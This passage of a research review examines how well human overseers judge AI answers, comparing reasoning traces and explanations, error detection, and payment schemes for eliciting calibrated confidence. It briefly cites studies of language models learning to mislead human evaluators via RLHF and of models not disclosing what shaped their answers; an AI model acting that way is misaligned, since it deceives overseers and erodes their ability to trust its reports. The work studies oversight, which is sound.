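The function z converts a proportion into a position on a standard bell curve, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.75) is about 0.67. A reader who accepts right and wrong answers equally often has a d′ of zero. People who saw traces accepted 75% of right answers and 54% of wrong ones, so their d′ was 0.67 − 0.10 = 0.57. The threshold, c, is zero for a neutral reader and negative for one who leans towards accepting.

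| | Accepted when right | Accepted when wrong | Accuracy | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.1% | 0.16 | −0.18 |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.5% | 0.57 | −0.39 |
| Summary of trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 57.5% | 0.39 | −0.22 |
| One-sided explanation | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.0% | 0.44 | −0.42 |
| Two-sided explanation | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% | 0.54 | −0.19 |

The paper also gives slightly different figures for precision (the share of accepted answers that were right) and recall (the share of right answers that people accepted). Because half the answers were wrong, they imply a false acceptance rate of

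$$F = \text{recall} \times \frac{1-\text{precision}}{\text{precision}}$$

This rate is 55% for traces (0.760 × 0.421 / 0.579), 53% for the answer only, 52% for summaries, 58% for one-sided explanations and 47% for two-sided ones. Using these rates changes each d′ by at most 0.07 and leaves their order the same.

People were almost equally accurate with traces and with two-sided explanations, but they made different errors. Given 100 right and 100 wrong answers, people with traces would accept 75 of the right ones and reject 46 of the wrong ones, while people with two-sided explanations would accept 68 and reject 53. Compared with seeing the answer alone, traces and one-sided explanations made people more willing to accept answers, while two-sided explanations barely changed their willingness. None of the five conditions worked well, since at a d′ of 0.57 readers can reach only about 61% accuracy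 when half the answers are wrong, however readily they accept answers.

### Did only two-sided explanations help?

Palod and colleagues' results do not support the sharp contrast in their abstract, which concludes that traces are "persuasive but not informative" and that only two-sided explanations improved people's ability to distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Compared with the answer alone, traces raised acceptance of right answers by about 15 points and hardly changed acceptance of wrong ones. Traces also matched two-sided explanations on d′, a measure of the ability to distinguish right answers from wrong ones. The paper's table shows that people accepted more right answers and rejected more wrong ones with either summaries or two-sided explanations than with the answer alone, although the text says this happened only with two-sided explanations. "Persuasive" fits one-sided explanations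 best, because they raised acceptance of wrong answers as well as right ones.

The significance tests compare each condition only with two-sided explanations, so they don't settle the question. Compared with two-sided explanations, the odds of a correct verdict were 28% lower with the answer alone (p = 0.032), and the odds of accepting a wrong answer were 73% higher with one-sided explanations (p = 0.017). The other ten comparisons of people's verdicts were not significant. With twelve tests, one or two such results could easily arise by chance, and neither would remain significant after a strict correction for multiple tests. In a simpler comparison, accuracy was 7.3 points higher with two-sided explanations than with the answer alone (95% confidence interval −2.6 to 17.0).

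No test directly compares reasoning traces with the answer alone. But accuracy was practically the same with traces as with two-sided explanations, so the evidence that each helps is about equally strong. The two d′ values differ by 0.03, which is meaningless given that each has a standard error of roughly 0.18.

Whether traces or two-sided explanations are better again depends on how often the AI is wrong. If people responded in the same way to an AI that was right 90% of the time, switching to two-sided explanations would lead them to accept about 7 fewer wrong answers and reject about 66 more right ones per 1,000 answers. The switch would be worthwhile only if accepting a wrong answer were at least nine times as harmful as rejecting a right one.

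Better arguments against the answer might improve this trade-off. In the paper's example, R1 solved an integral correctly. The arguments against its answer were that a symmetry property "might be misapplied" and that someone could make certain slips in the calculation, but none identified an actual mistake. Such warnings apply to almost any answer, so they may make readers accept fewer answers without helping them find errors.

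Participants also rated their confidence in each verdict from 1 to 7, but the paper does not report the results. The study therefore measures discrimination and false acceptance but not calibration. The ratings would have been hard to interpret anyway, because the scale ran from "Highly Unlikely" to "Highly Likely", which doesn't fit a question about confidence.

### Traces that readers found helpful

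After each verdict, participants said whether the AI's reasoning had helped them understand how it reached its answer. The percentages in the paper are detailed enough to reconstruct the underlying counts:

| | Verdicts | AI was right | Accepted when right | Accepted when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trace, rated helpful | 113 | 55% | 89% | 84% |
| Trace, rated unhelpful | 87 | 44% | 53% | 22% |
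| Two-sided, rated helpful | 139 | 53% | 73% | 45% |
| Two-sided, rated unhelpful | 53 | 43% | 52% | 50% |

When people found a reasoning trace helpful, they accepted the answer 87% of the time, although it was right only 55% of the time. Of the 46 wrong answers they rejected, 38 came with a trace they called unhelpful. People therefore have little reason to accept an answer because its trace is clear, though a confusing trace may be a useful warning. But participants rated the trace after giving their verdict, so some may have called it unhelpful because they had already rejected the answer. With two-sided explanations, by contrast, people distinguished right from wrong answers only when they found the explanation helpful.

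The best presentation may also depend on what the reader knows. When people said they could not solve a problem, they were right 59% of the time with a trace, 57% with a two-sided explanation and 47% with the answer alone. When they said they knew the answer immediately, they did best with the answer alone (80%), compared with 64% with a trace and 62% with a two-sided explanation. These last groups were small, but long explanations might distract people who could have checked the answer themselves.

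### Which errors do people notice?

Researchers can measure error detection more directly by planting known errors in a model's reasoning. *Critical or Compliant?* (Park, Deng and colleagues, 2025) used 400 moral scenarios, each with an image and a short text. Each of 800 people read one AI verdict on whether the behaviour in a scenario was acceptable, along with step-by-step reasoning. They then said whether the reasoning contained a factual or logical error, and rated how much they agreed with the verdict and trusted the system.

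| Reasoning | Reported an error | d′ | Trust (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 15.5% | – | 3.23 |
| Missing an important step | 39.4% | 0.75 | 2.86 |
| Contradictory | 69.0% | 1.51 | 2.33 |
| Containing an invented detail | 66.3% | 1.44 | 2.22 |

Readers can see a contradiction or an invented detail on the page, but to catch a missing step they have to notice that something is absent. Some readers may also have thought the missing step too obvious to mention. Park and colleagues examined the natural output of six AI models and found that missing steps were the most common problem, occurring in roughly 56% to 68% of explanations.

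People who noticed an error in flawed reasoning gave the AI an average trust rating of 1.99, while those who missed it gave 3.12, almost as high as the rating for sound reasoning. People often missed the errors. The study did not measure how confident they were in their verdicts.

Confident wording lowered the share of people who reported an error to 40.5%, from 50.4% with hedged wording. Park and colleagues interpret this as reduced scrutiny. But these percentages appear to include cases where the reasoning was sound, because people reported errors in about 58% of the flawed cases. Confident wording may have made people less willing to report any error, real or not, without making real errors harder to see.

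People do better when the reasoning is short and the subject is familiar. In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), 125 people checked four- to seven-step solutions to school mathematics problems. Their accuracy was 73.5% with plain text and 85.6% with an interactive diagram of the same steps, and they were also faster with the diagram (58 seconds versus 65). However, 450 of the 500 solutions in the researchers' pool contained an error. If participants saw errors that often, we can learn little from the results about how often they would reject sound reasoning.

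Adding structure to the reasoning does not always help people spot errors. Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, showed 50 people GPT-5's reasoning in six formats. With plain step-by-step reasoning, participants located 95.5% of the planted errors and wrongly reported an error in 7.7% of the sound traces. When the model wrote a plan before carrying it out, they located 57.1% of the errors and gave false alarms on 19.2% of the sound traces. When it divided the problem into smaller questions, the rates were 90.5% and 20.8%, yet participants most often chose this format as the best for critical evaluation. The differences in false alarms are uncertain because each format received at most 50 verdicts, so a difference of this size may come from only three people.

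Plain text did worst in one study and best in the other, but these results may not conflict. Zhou and colleagues changed only how they displayed the reasoning, while Lim and colleagues prompted the model differently for each format and so gave people different reasoning to check. An interface that makes the same steps easier to follow may help even if asking the model for a more elaborate argument does not.

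### When the overseer knows something the AI does not

Overseers sometimes have information that would justify rejecting the AI's answer. Chen, Gao and Liang (2025) studied this in *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge*, with 752 people acting as hiring managers. Participants predicted whether the employer would hire each candidate, saw an AI's recommendation, and then made a final decision. For the first 20 candidates, they had the same ratings of education and experience as the AI. For the next 20, they also had a rating of personality fit, and the researchers told them the AI lacked it.

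When people had the personality rating, their final decisions agreed with the AI 77.3% of the time without reasoning, 81.3% with brief reasoning and 81.7% with extensive reasoning. The rating improved their accuracy by 18.2 points without reasoning, 16.2 with brief reasoning and 15.0 with extensive reasoning. The gains may have been smaller with reasoning partly because it had already made people slightly more accurate on the first 20 candidates, leaving less room for improvement. Still, people who saw the reasoning deferred more to an AI that they knew was missing an important fact.

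### Why careful reading may not be enough

A reasoning trace may not reflect how the model reached its answer. In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026) inserted artificial reasoning into the traces of three reasoning models. The insertions reliably changed the models' answers, but when asked to explain the changed answers, the models usually gave unrelated reasons. For the most extreme insertions, the models failed to disclose the influence more than 90% of the time.

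Whether the displayed reasoning shows how the model reached its answer may not matter to readers who can check every step, because a valid proof establishes its conclusion however the model arrived at it. It does matter to readers who can't check the steps and instead treat careful-looking reasoning as a sign that the model worked carefully. Palod and colleagues suspect that their participants did this when they saw familiar problem-solving phrases, and they cite research that found only a loose connection between whether a trace is correct and whether the answer is. Many readers never see the trace. *When the Chain Breaks* (2026) points out that mainstream products often hide the intermediate steps, and several leading developers show summaries instead.

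Length is another obstacle. *RETRACE* (Felder, Miller and colleagues, 2025) mentions a small reasoning model that averages over 15,000 tokens per mathematics question. That is roughly 11,000 words, which would take about 45 minutes to read at an ordinary pace, without checking anything. By comparison, the exam-problem study was meant to take 20 minutes for eight problems, or at most two and a half minutes each on average.

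Felder and colleagues asked 18 people to examine reasoning traces as plain text or in interactive displays that grouped the steps into labelled phases. With plain text, participants' estimates of how much of the trace the model had spent checking its work were off by a median of 14.6 percentage points. The displays almost eliminated this error, partly because they showed the proportion directly. One participant said that useful information in a plain trace can go unnoticed "because I just give up on reading it".

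Better comprehension did not lead to better verdicts in that study. With plain text, 17 of the 18 participants judged the AI's answer correctly, compared with 17 and 16 for the two displays. Median confidence was 4 or 5 out of 5 throughout. The problems were so easy that the displays could hardly have improved accuracy, so the result doesn't show whether they would help with harder problems. Some participants became more doubtful when they saw the model check itself repeatedly, but most of the others said that understanding the process made them more confident.

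Even with unlimited time, a reader may judge long reasoning traces less well than short ones. If a reader wrongly objects to 2% of sound steps, they will object to about 8% of sound traces with four steps and 64% of those with 50. An objection to a long trace is therefore weak evidence of an error, and a reader who learns to ignore such doubts will probably miss some real errors too.

### Grading the reasoning as well as the answer

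Some overseers have to judge both a model's answer and its reasoning. These judgements need separate labels, because a model can reach the right answer through bad reasoning. *Rationale-Aware Answer Verification by Pairwise Self-Evaluation* (2024) found that many solutions with correct answers had invalid reasoning. AI verifiers trained on those solutions tended to choose solutions with similarly faulty reasoning.

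Human graders may also let the answer influence how they judge the reasoning. In the moral-scenario study, people who agreed more with the AI's verdict reported fewer errors, although the correlation was modest (−0.29). Noticing errors could also have led people to disagree with the verdict.

Reasoning is sound if it starts from true premises and every step is valid. Sound reasoning always leads to a right answer, so an overseer should never be more confident that the reasoning is sound than that the answer is right. Laboratories could use this rule to find inconsistent ratings without knowing the correct answers.

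An overseer can be perfectly calibrated on each step of a reasoning trace and still be overconfident about the whole trace. If they are 95% sure of each of 20 steps and errors occur independently, they should be only 36% sure that all the steps are correct. If errors tend to occur together, the figure is higher, but it cannot exceed 95%. An overseer who reports 95% for the whole trace would therefore almost certainly be overconfident.

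Graders may also disagree about which steps matter. When Lim and colleagues asked participants which step led most directly to the answer, agreement beyond chance ranged from 0.11 to 0.37 across the six formats, where 1 is perfect agreement. If a laboratory asks graders to assess only the most important step, they may therefore assess different steps.

More specific instructions might help graders notice missing steps. Park and colleagues tested this with AI judges. The judges detected 31% of missing steps when given a general instruction to look for errors, and 79% when given a list of error types. The list improved discrimination, because the judges wrongly reported errors in 20% of sound reasoning under both instructions. An instruction aimed specifically at missing steps raised detection to 90% but false alarms to 50%, so discrimination (d′) fell from 1.65 with the list to 1.28. A similar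 instruction could make human graders more suspicious without making them better at telling flawed reasoning from sound reasoning, so a laboratory should test it on both.

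## How should overseers be asked, and paid, for their confidence?

Payment can change what overseers report as much as instructions can. The bonus in Recchia and colleagues' web-research study, for example, rewarded correct answers but not calibration. Under a proper scoring rule, payment instead depends on both the stated probability and the outcome, so that overseers earn the most on average by reporting honestly.

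### Why honesty pays under a proper scoring rule

Suppose an overseer believes that an answer is correct with probability p, and reports r. The Brier penalty is (1 − r)² if the answer is correct and r² if it is wrong, so the overseer should expect a penalty of

$$p(1-r)^2 + (1-p)r^2 = (r-p)^2 + p(1-p)$$

The last term doesn't depend on the report, so the expected penalty is smallest when r = p. An overseer who is 80% confident but reports 90% adds 0.01 to their expected penalty.

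The logarithmic rule gives a score of log r if the answer is correct and log(1 − r) if it is wrong. The expected score and its slope are

$$E(r) = p\log r + (1-p)\log(1-r), \qquad E'(r) = \frac{p}{r} - \frac{1-p}{1-r} = \frac{p-r}{r(1-r)}$$

The slope is positive when r is below p and negative when r is above it, so the score is again highest at r = p.

Many reasonable-looking payment rules give overseers a reason to misreport their confidence. Suppose an overseer who reports confidence r earns r dollars if the answer is correct and 1 − r dollars if it is wrong. If their actual confidence is p, they expect to earn (1 − p) + (2p − 1)r dollars. This rises with r whenever p is above one half, so someone who is 51% sure maximizes their expected payment by reporting 100%.

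Of the two proper rules, the logarithmic one penalizes confident errors more heavily. A judge who is right 80% of the time but always reports 99% gets a Brier score of 0.196, still better than the 0.25 for always reporting 50%. With logarithms to base 2, the same judge averages −1.34, worse than the −1 for always reporting 50%. The logarithmic penalty for a wrong answer at 100% is infinite, so anyone who uses that rule has to cap the scale. Khan and colleagues' 95% cap would limit the worst score to −4.3.

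### A score for debate judges

Michael and colleagues gave each debate judge a score of

$$\log_2(p^*) - 0.05\,t$$

where p* is the judge's final probability for the correct answer and t is the number of extra rounds the judge requested. A judge who requests two extra rounds and then reports 90% scores −0.25 if right and −3.42 if wrong. The penalty for extra rounds doesn't affect honesty, because the judge can no longer change it when making the final report.

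The penalty does affect when judges should stop. The researchers chose 0.05 so that a judge at 90% would benefit from another round even if it raised their confidence by only two points. A judge at 50% would benefit only if the round moved them to about 63% in one direction or the other. Judges often stopped too early, and Michael and colleagues suspect that the time and effort of another round acted as a further penalty.

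After the penalty for extra rounds, judges' scores averaged −0.89 in debates between humans. In the other three conditions, they averaged between −1.16 and −1.24, so judges would have scored better by reporting 50% at the start and stopping.

Judges earned an hourly wage that did not depend on their score, and the researchers ranked them by average score on a leaderboard. The screen showed judges what they would score if either answer turned out to be correct. Judges who want the highest possible average do best by reporting honestly, but someone who cares only about coming first may have reason to gamble on extreme reports. Judges also reported probabilities before the final round. Debaters could see these reports, but they did not count towards the score, so a judge could, without losing points, understate their confidence in one side to make it argue harder.

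### A payment that rewards claiming certainty

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, hired ten students to judge whether AI-written programs were correct. The students rated the probability that each program was correct as 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%, so a rating of 0% meant full confidence that the program was incorrect. A right verdict earned $9 at full confidence and $4 at 75% confidence. A wrong verdict earned $1 at full confidence and $2 at 75%, and a rating of 50% always earned $2.

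A student whose verdict is right with probability p earns, on average, 9p + (1 − p) = 1 + 8p dollars by claiming full confidence and 4p + 2(1 − p) = 2 + 2p dollars by claiming 75%.

| Chance that the verdict is right | Claim 100% | Claim 75% | Say "unsure" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | $5.00 | $3.00 | $2.00 |
| 60% | $5.80 | $3.20 | $2.00 |
| 75% | $7.00 | $3.50 | $2.00 |
| 90% | $8.20 | $3.80 | $2.00 |

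Claiming full confidence earns the most whenever p is above one sixth. Students can choose the verdict they think more likely, so their p is never below one half. They therefore always earn the most by claiming to be certain, even when they are guessing.

Wen and colleagues say they wanted to discourage ratings of 50%, and they warn readers not to treat the ratings as true probabilities. The verdicts are more trustworthy than the ratings, because choosing the more likely verdict always pays more. In the study's question-answering task, evaluators earned $3 for a correct evaluation and $1.50 for a wrong one, regardless of confidence, so they had no financial incentive to exaggerate their confidence or to calibrate it.

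A proper payment could keep the same maximum of $9 and minimum of $1. If the payment is $9 minus eight times the Brier penalty, a verdict given with 75% confidence earns $8.50 when right and $4.50 when wrong, and "unsure" always earns $7. Students then earn the most on average by saying "unsure" when their chance of being right is below 62.5%, claiming 75% when it is between 62.5% and 87.5%, and claiming 100% above that.

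The drawback is that a student who never tests the program can collect $7 by saying "unsure", so careful work adds at most $2. Under the original payments it could add $4, because a student who guesses expects $5 and one who becomes certain earns $9. Honest reporting and hard work can therefore require different incentives, and a laboratory that wants both may need to raise the stakes or check effort separately.

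### When paying for confidence changes the verdict

A proper scoring rule can still distort the answer. *Nondistortionary belief elicitation* (Pęski and Stewart, 2025) describes someone who answers a multiple-choice question and is then paid for accurately reporting how likely that answer is to be right. If they are unsure which option is right but know that one is wrong, they can choose the wrong one and report 0%.

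Suppose an overseer thinks options A, B, C and D have a 40%, 30%, 30% and 0% chance of being correct, and is paid $1 minus the Brier penalty for the confidence report. Choosing A and reporting 40% earns 76 cents on average, while choosing D and reporting 0% earns the full dollar. The overseer will choose A only if a correct answer earns a separate bonus of more than 60 cents.

This problem doesn't arise with two options, because being 70% sure of one answer is the same as being 30% sure of the other. Any bonus for the right answer is therefore enough to favour the honest choice. With more options, a laboratory can ask for the probability of every option and pay for either the answer or the probabilities, chosen at random.

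Another solution is a procedure named after the economists Gordon Becker, Morris DeGroot and Jacob Marschak. The overseer states the lowest chance of winning at which they would swap a bet on their own answer for a lottery with the same prize. A computer then draws a chance at random. If it is higher than the one the overseer stated, they play the lottery at the drawn chance. Otherwise, they win the prize if their answer is right. An overseer who thinks their answer has probability p of being right, and reports p honestly, has an overall chance of winning of (1 + p²)/2. This is highest when they choose the answer they think is most likely. In the example, it is 58% for option A and 50% for option D.

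The same difficulty affects bonuses for predicting one's own test score, as in Fernandes and colleagues' second experiment with ChatGPT. Someone could earn the bonus by deliberately failing every question and predicting a score of zero. Participants' scores were too high for many of them to have done this, but a larger bonus would make it more tempting.

### Risk aversion and complicated rules

The derivations assume that people care only about their average payment. *Identification of misreported beliefs* (2021) notes that ordinary scoring rules require people to be neutral about risk and to have no personal stake in the outcome. A risk-averse overseer will report a confidence closer to 50% than their true belief, because this makes the payment depend less on the outcome. For example, suppose the payment is a fixed sum multiplied by one minus the Brier penalty, and the overseer's satisfaction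 grows with the square root of the money. An overseer who is 80% confident would then do best to report about 74%.

*The Binarized Scoring Rule of Belief Elicitation* (Hossain and Okui, 2009) proposed paying people with chances to win a fixed prize. A more accurate report gives a higher chance of winning, so anyone who prefers a higher chance should report honestly, whatever their attitude to risk. This doesn't help with overseers who have a personal stake in the outcome.

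Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022), in *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, tested whether people respond this way. They told students the probability that a computer had selected a red urn and asked them to report it on a slider for a chance to win $8. All the students were told that honest reporting gave them the best chance of winning. When they also saw exactly how each report affected their chances, 41.5% of reports differed from the given probability, compared with 21.7% when they did not.

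The misreports in the first group tended towards 50%, but the students' attitudes to risk did not predict who made them. A more likely reason is that hedging looked attractive and cost very little:

| Report, when the true probability of red is 80% | Chance of winning if red | Chance of winning if blue | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 96% | 36% | 84% |
| 70% | 91% | 51% | 83% |
| 50% | 75% | 75% | 75% |

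Reporting 70% instead of 80% raises the chance of winning by 15 percentage points if the urn is blue and lowers it by only 5 if it is red. The overall chance falls by one point, which is hard to see without calculating it. One student wrote that staying at 50–50 guaranteed a 75% chance of winning. Giving students a calculator that worked out the overall chance lowered the rate of misreports to 32.5%, which was still higher than when they saw no details.

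This kind of hedging could also distort the results of a calibration study. If overseers are right 80% of the time and believe they are right 90% of the time, but report 80% confidence, they will look perfectly calibrated despite being overconfident.

Simply asking people may work as well as paying them. Banko-Ferran, Burdea and Woon (2026) found in *A Horserace of Methods for Eliciting Induced Beliefs Online* that both the prize-based rule and a version of the lottery procedure took more time and effort than an unpaid question, with no clear gain in accuracy. The prize-based rule produced larger errors than the unpaid question. People who were better at probabilistic reasoning made fewer errors with the lottery procedure, but not with the prize-based rule.

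However, both experiments only asked people to report a probability they had been given, which takes little work. Overseers first have to examine an AI's answer, and payment may encourage them to do so properly. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (Lehmann, 2024) reviews a trial by Karger and colleagues in which 1,284 people made forecasts. People who were paid according to how closely their forecasts matched those of proven forecasters were significantly more accurate than people who were simply asked. The researchers explained the payment with examples rather than describing exactly how it worked.

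The safest choice for overseers is probably a proper scoring rule with a short explanation, such as "you will earn the most on average by reporting what you really believe". Danz and colleagues offered the full details on request after the experiment, and only one of the 60 students in that group asked for them.

### Scales, sliders and typed numbers

A coarse scale can make well-calibrated overseers look miscalibrated. On Wen and colleagues' five-point scale, an overseer who is 90% sure has to choose between 75% and 100%. If overseers whose confidence is spread evenly between 87.5% and 100% all round up, they will be right about 94% of the time and look 6 points overconfident.

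A scale from 0 to 100 avoids most of this rounding. In *PJ's Elicitation Toolbox*, the economist Paul J. Healy recommends having people type in a number. He also recommends explaining the payment in the opening instructions or an optional pop-up window, to keep the decision screen uncluttered. He cautions that only some of the toolbox's advice has scientific support. Typing a number also avoids the risk that a slider's starting position will suggest an answer.

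Typing a number may not suit people who misunderstand how they are paid. *Belief elicitation in the presence of naïve respondents* compared stating a probability with a "clock" procedure, in which an alternative lottery's chance of winning rises until the participant stops it. The clock was more accurate when enough participants were naive, partly because people were more likely to find the best strategy with it.

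Verbal labels such as "guess", "leaning" and "certain", the three levels used in *PADMÉ*, are quick to use and easy to understand. They rank verdicts by confidence, which is enough for choosing which ones to recheck. But one annotator may use "certain" to mean 80% and another to mean 99%, and computing a Brier score requires assigning each label a probability.

Asking individual annotators for probabilities can also reveal doubts that plain labels hide. If every annotator is 51% sure that a picture shows a truck, they will all label it "truck" and appear unanimous. Collins, Bhatt and Weller (2022), in *Eliciting and Learning with Soft Labels from Every Annotator*, asked 248 people to type probabilities for the most likely label and, if they wished, the second most likely, and to tick any labels that were definitely wrong. Image classifiers trained on these answers from about six annotators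 per image performed about as well as those trained on plain labels from 51 annotators per image. Each answer took much longer, so the method saved less working time than the drop in annotators suggests. It might also help with preference labels, where many comparisons are close, but judging two essays takes far more effort than recognising a truck.

Overseers can also report their confidence before and after they see the AI's answer. If the question and scale stay the same, the difference shows how much the answer changed their confidence, and the first report shows whether they were already miscalibrated. To make overseers take the first report seriously, a laboratory could pay for one of the two reports, chosen at random. Paying for both would let risk-averse overseers use one report to hedge against the other. Pęski and Stewart cite experiments in which some people hedged in this way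 when they were paid for both a choice and a stated belief.

### Checking a sample of the verdicts

All these rules need a correct answer to score against, but proper scoring still works if experts can supply answers later for only some of the verdicts. As Lehmann explains, multiplying every payment by the probability of a check doesn't change which report earns the most. A laboratory could have an expert check one verdict in 20 and pay 20 times as much for each one checked. Without the higher payment, the incentive to report accurately would be tiny. With an $8 prize, misreporting by 10 points costs an overseer 8 cents on average if every verdict is checked, but only 0.4 cents if one in 20 is.

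The laboratory must choose at random which verdicts experts check. If it sends them only low-confidence verdicts, an overseer can avoid every check by reporting 95%. Sending doubtful verdicts to experts is otherwise a sensible use of confidence reports, so this problem is easy to overlook.

Expert checks work less well for preference labels, because a careful annotator and an expert may disagree. *How Humans Help LLMs* calculates how many labels an expert would have to check to tell whether an annotator is working carefully. On three of four real datasets, it would take roughly 100 to 500, even under optimistic assumptions. If an annotator produces 1,000 labels a week, experts would have to check roughly 10% to 50% of a week's labels.

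The paper proposes showing annotators some comparisons twice and checking whether they give the same label. In its model, an annotator judges a share η of the comparisons carefully and labels the rest at random. The probabilities of matching an expert and of matching their own earlier label are

$$P(\text{match expert}) = \frac{1+\bar{c}\,\eta}{2}, \qquad P(\text{match self}) = \frac{1+(1-\delta)\,\eta}{2}$$

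Here c̄ measures how strongly the annotator's and expert's preferences agree, and δ/2 is the chance that a careful annotator changes their mind. If careful annotators and experts each prefer response A to response B 70% of the time, c̄ is only 0.16. A fully careful annotator would then match the expert 58% of the time, and one who is careful half the time would match 54% of the time. If δ is 0.1, they would match their own earlier choices 95% and 72.5% of the time, a difference that is much easier to detect.

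The paper also compares two ways of paying for consistency. One gives a fixed bonus to annotators who match themselves at least a certain number of times, and the other pays annotators in proportion to their matches. Both fall short of what the company could achieve if it could observe annotators' care directly. With n repeated comparisons, the shortfall shrinks in proportion to 1/√(n log n) for the bonus and 1/n for proportional pay. Increasing n from 100 to 400 would cut the shortfall by a factor of about 2.3 with the bonus and 4 with proportional pay. These results are theoretical, and real annotators may respond differently.

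Consistency is evidence of care, but little evidence of accuracy or calibration. An annotator who always picks the longer response will be perfectly consistent. The model also represents careless labels as coin flips, but Ghafouri and colleagues found that inconsistency in two RLHF datasets leaned systematically in particular directions.

### Paying people to agree with each other

Laboratories can also score overseers against one another, which requires no expert. The simplest method, output agreement, pays two people when their answers match. Lehmann describes an early use in which pairs of players labelled images and earned points when their labels matched. A player who recognised an Iberian lynx would do better to type "lynx" than "Iberian lynx", because the other player probably wouldn't know the species.

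The same incentive can make overseers hide their doubts. Suppose an AI is right 75% of the time, and each overseer finds 80% of its right answers and 40% of its wrong ones convincing. An overseer who isn't convinced by an answer should think it 50% likely to be right, but 60% likely to have convinced another overseer. If overseers are paid for matching each other's judgments, the unconvinced overseer should say "correct". If everyone reasons this way, they will accept every answer.

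Peer prediction, which Nolan Miller, Paul Resnick and Richard Zeckhauser proposed in 2005, corrects for this by treating each overseer's verdict as a forecast of another's. In the example, a convinced overseer should expect another overseer to be convinced 74% of the time, while an unconvinced overseer should expect this 60% of the time. The laboratory treats "correct" as a forecast of 74% and "incorrect" as a forecast of 60%, then uses a proper scoring rule to score the forecast against another overseer's verdict. Honest verdicts then earn the most, provided the other overseers are honest too.

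The laboratory has to know all these probabilities, and the overseers have to hold the same ones. Even then, overseers can earn more by coordinating. If they all say "correct" every time, their average Brier penalty is 0.07, compared with 0.21 for honest verdicts. Lehmann describes an experiment by Gao and colleagues in which online workers repeatedly played a simple peer-prediction game and quickly learned to coordinate on false reports. Workers on fixed pay were more truthful. The game favoured fixed pay because telling the truth required no effort, and the repeated rounds made coordination easier.

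The Bayesian truth serum, which Dražen Prelec proposed in 2004, works even if the laboratory doesn't know the probabilities. Each person gives an answer and predicts how others will answer. An answer scores well if it is more common than people predicted, and accurate predictions also earn points. In the example, if the AI's answer is wrong, 60% of overseers will say "incorrect", but their typical prediction for that verdict will be only about 34%, so it earns a positive score. If the AI's answer is right, only 20% will say "incorrect", against a prediction of about 28%, so that verdict loses points.

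This method needs many respondents with the same initial beliefs, and they can still do at least as well by coordinating. It also works only for answers in categories, so it can reward an honest "correct" or "incorrect" but not a confidence of 80%. *The Wisdom of the Crowd and Higher-Order Beliefs* (2021) proposes a method that handles probabilities. It infers the truth from people's beliefs and their predictions of the average belief, then scores beliefs against that inferred truth. This method also relies on other people reporting honestly.

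There is little evidence that such methods work in practice. Most experiments on the truth serum simply told participants that honest answers would earn the most, without explaining how. Lehmann calls this the intimidation method and finds that it reliably improves accuracy. In one set of experiments, people told this claimed to recognise fewer invented names. But the statement can be false, because honesty earns the most only if other people are honest and the method's assumptions hold. An overseer who discovers this may stop trusting the laboratory's instructions. Lehmann concludes that the evidence is too weak to recommend these mechanisms yet, and that proper scoring is better when someone can check the truth.

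### When everyone makes the same mistake

Paying overseers for agreement fails if they share an error, even if they don't deliberately coordinate. In the example above, two honest overseers would agree on whether an answer was correct only 64% of the time, but they would almost always agree on whether its explanation was long. They can therefore earn more by accepting long explanations and rejecting short ones, whether or not length is related to accuracy.

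A persuasive false answer creates the same problem. If 80% of overseers accept it, an overseer who has found the error will agree with a randomly chosen colleague only 20% of the time. If each person's probability is scored against the average verdict, a report of 80% would get the best score, although the answer is false. The Bayesian truth serum might reward the minority if it is larger than people expected, but it can't help if nobody notices the error.

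Selecting overseers for agreement has a similar effect. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* describes how OpenAI screened annotators for its InstructGPT models partly by how often they agreed with the researchers, with a flexible cut-off at 75%. This suits OpenAI's stated aim of reproducing the researchers' preferences, but it also favours people who share the researchers' mistakes, which is a problem when the aim is to find out whether answers are true.

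Scoring overseers by their agreement with a reference group is safer when the group's members have an independent reason to be right. In Karger and colleagues' trial, participants tried to match skilled forecasters who were themselves scored against real outcomes. A laboratory could similarly score overseers against a small panel of experts and test the panel on questions with known answers. It should also have experts check some of the verdicts on which overseers were unanimous and confident, since there is no disagreement to reveal errors in those cases. If 10% of those verdicts were wrong, a random sample of 30 would have a 96% chance of containing at least one error.

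## Can training, counter-arguments, recalibration or pooling fix miscalibrated confidence?

Good payment rules lead overseers to report what they believe, but those beliefs can still be wrong. Laboratories could train overseers to judge their own accuracy better or make them look for reasons to doubt an answer. Laboratories could also correct the reports afterwards or combine reports from several people.

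### Training with feedback

Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980), in *Training for calibration*, had people make 200 probability judgements in each of 11 sessions. After every session, the researchers gave each person a graph of their confidence against their accuracy and discussed it with them for 5 to 10 minutes (Stone and Opel, 2000, *Training to Improve Calibration and Discrimination*). People became considerably better calibrated, and almost all of the improvement followed the first round of feedback. A second experiment with three sessions produced the same pattern.

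Such fast learning suggests people learned something simple. Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980), in *Reasons for Confidence*, propose that they merely adjusted the numbers they reported, for instance saying 80% where they would once have said 90%. That habit helps only on tasks where people are overconfident by a similar amount. The training carried over modestly to several related tasks and not at all to two others.

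Feedback on calibration also doesn't teach people to recognise wrong answers. Stone and Opel gave some participants feedback on their judgements about art history and taught others about the art. The feedback reduced overconfidence without changing discrimination, while the teaching improved discrimination but increased overconfidence. An overseer who takes a surgery course before checking surgical answers may therefore catch more errors and still need calibration training.

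A study of 70 Canadian intelligence analysts shows most clearly the risk that people learn only to report lower confidence. Kelly and Mandel (2024), in *The effect of calibration training on the calibration of intelligence analysts' judgments*, tested the analysts before and after a commercial online course lasting three to four hours. The course taught them to compare a bet on their own answer with a bet on a wheel whose chance of winning matched their stated confidence. It also taught them to assume their answer was wrong and explain why, and gave them feedback on six practice tests.

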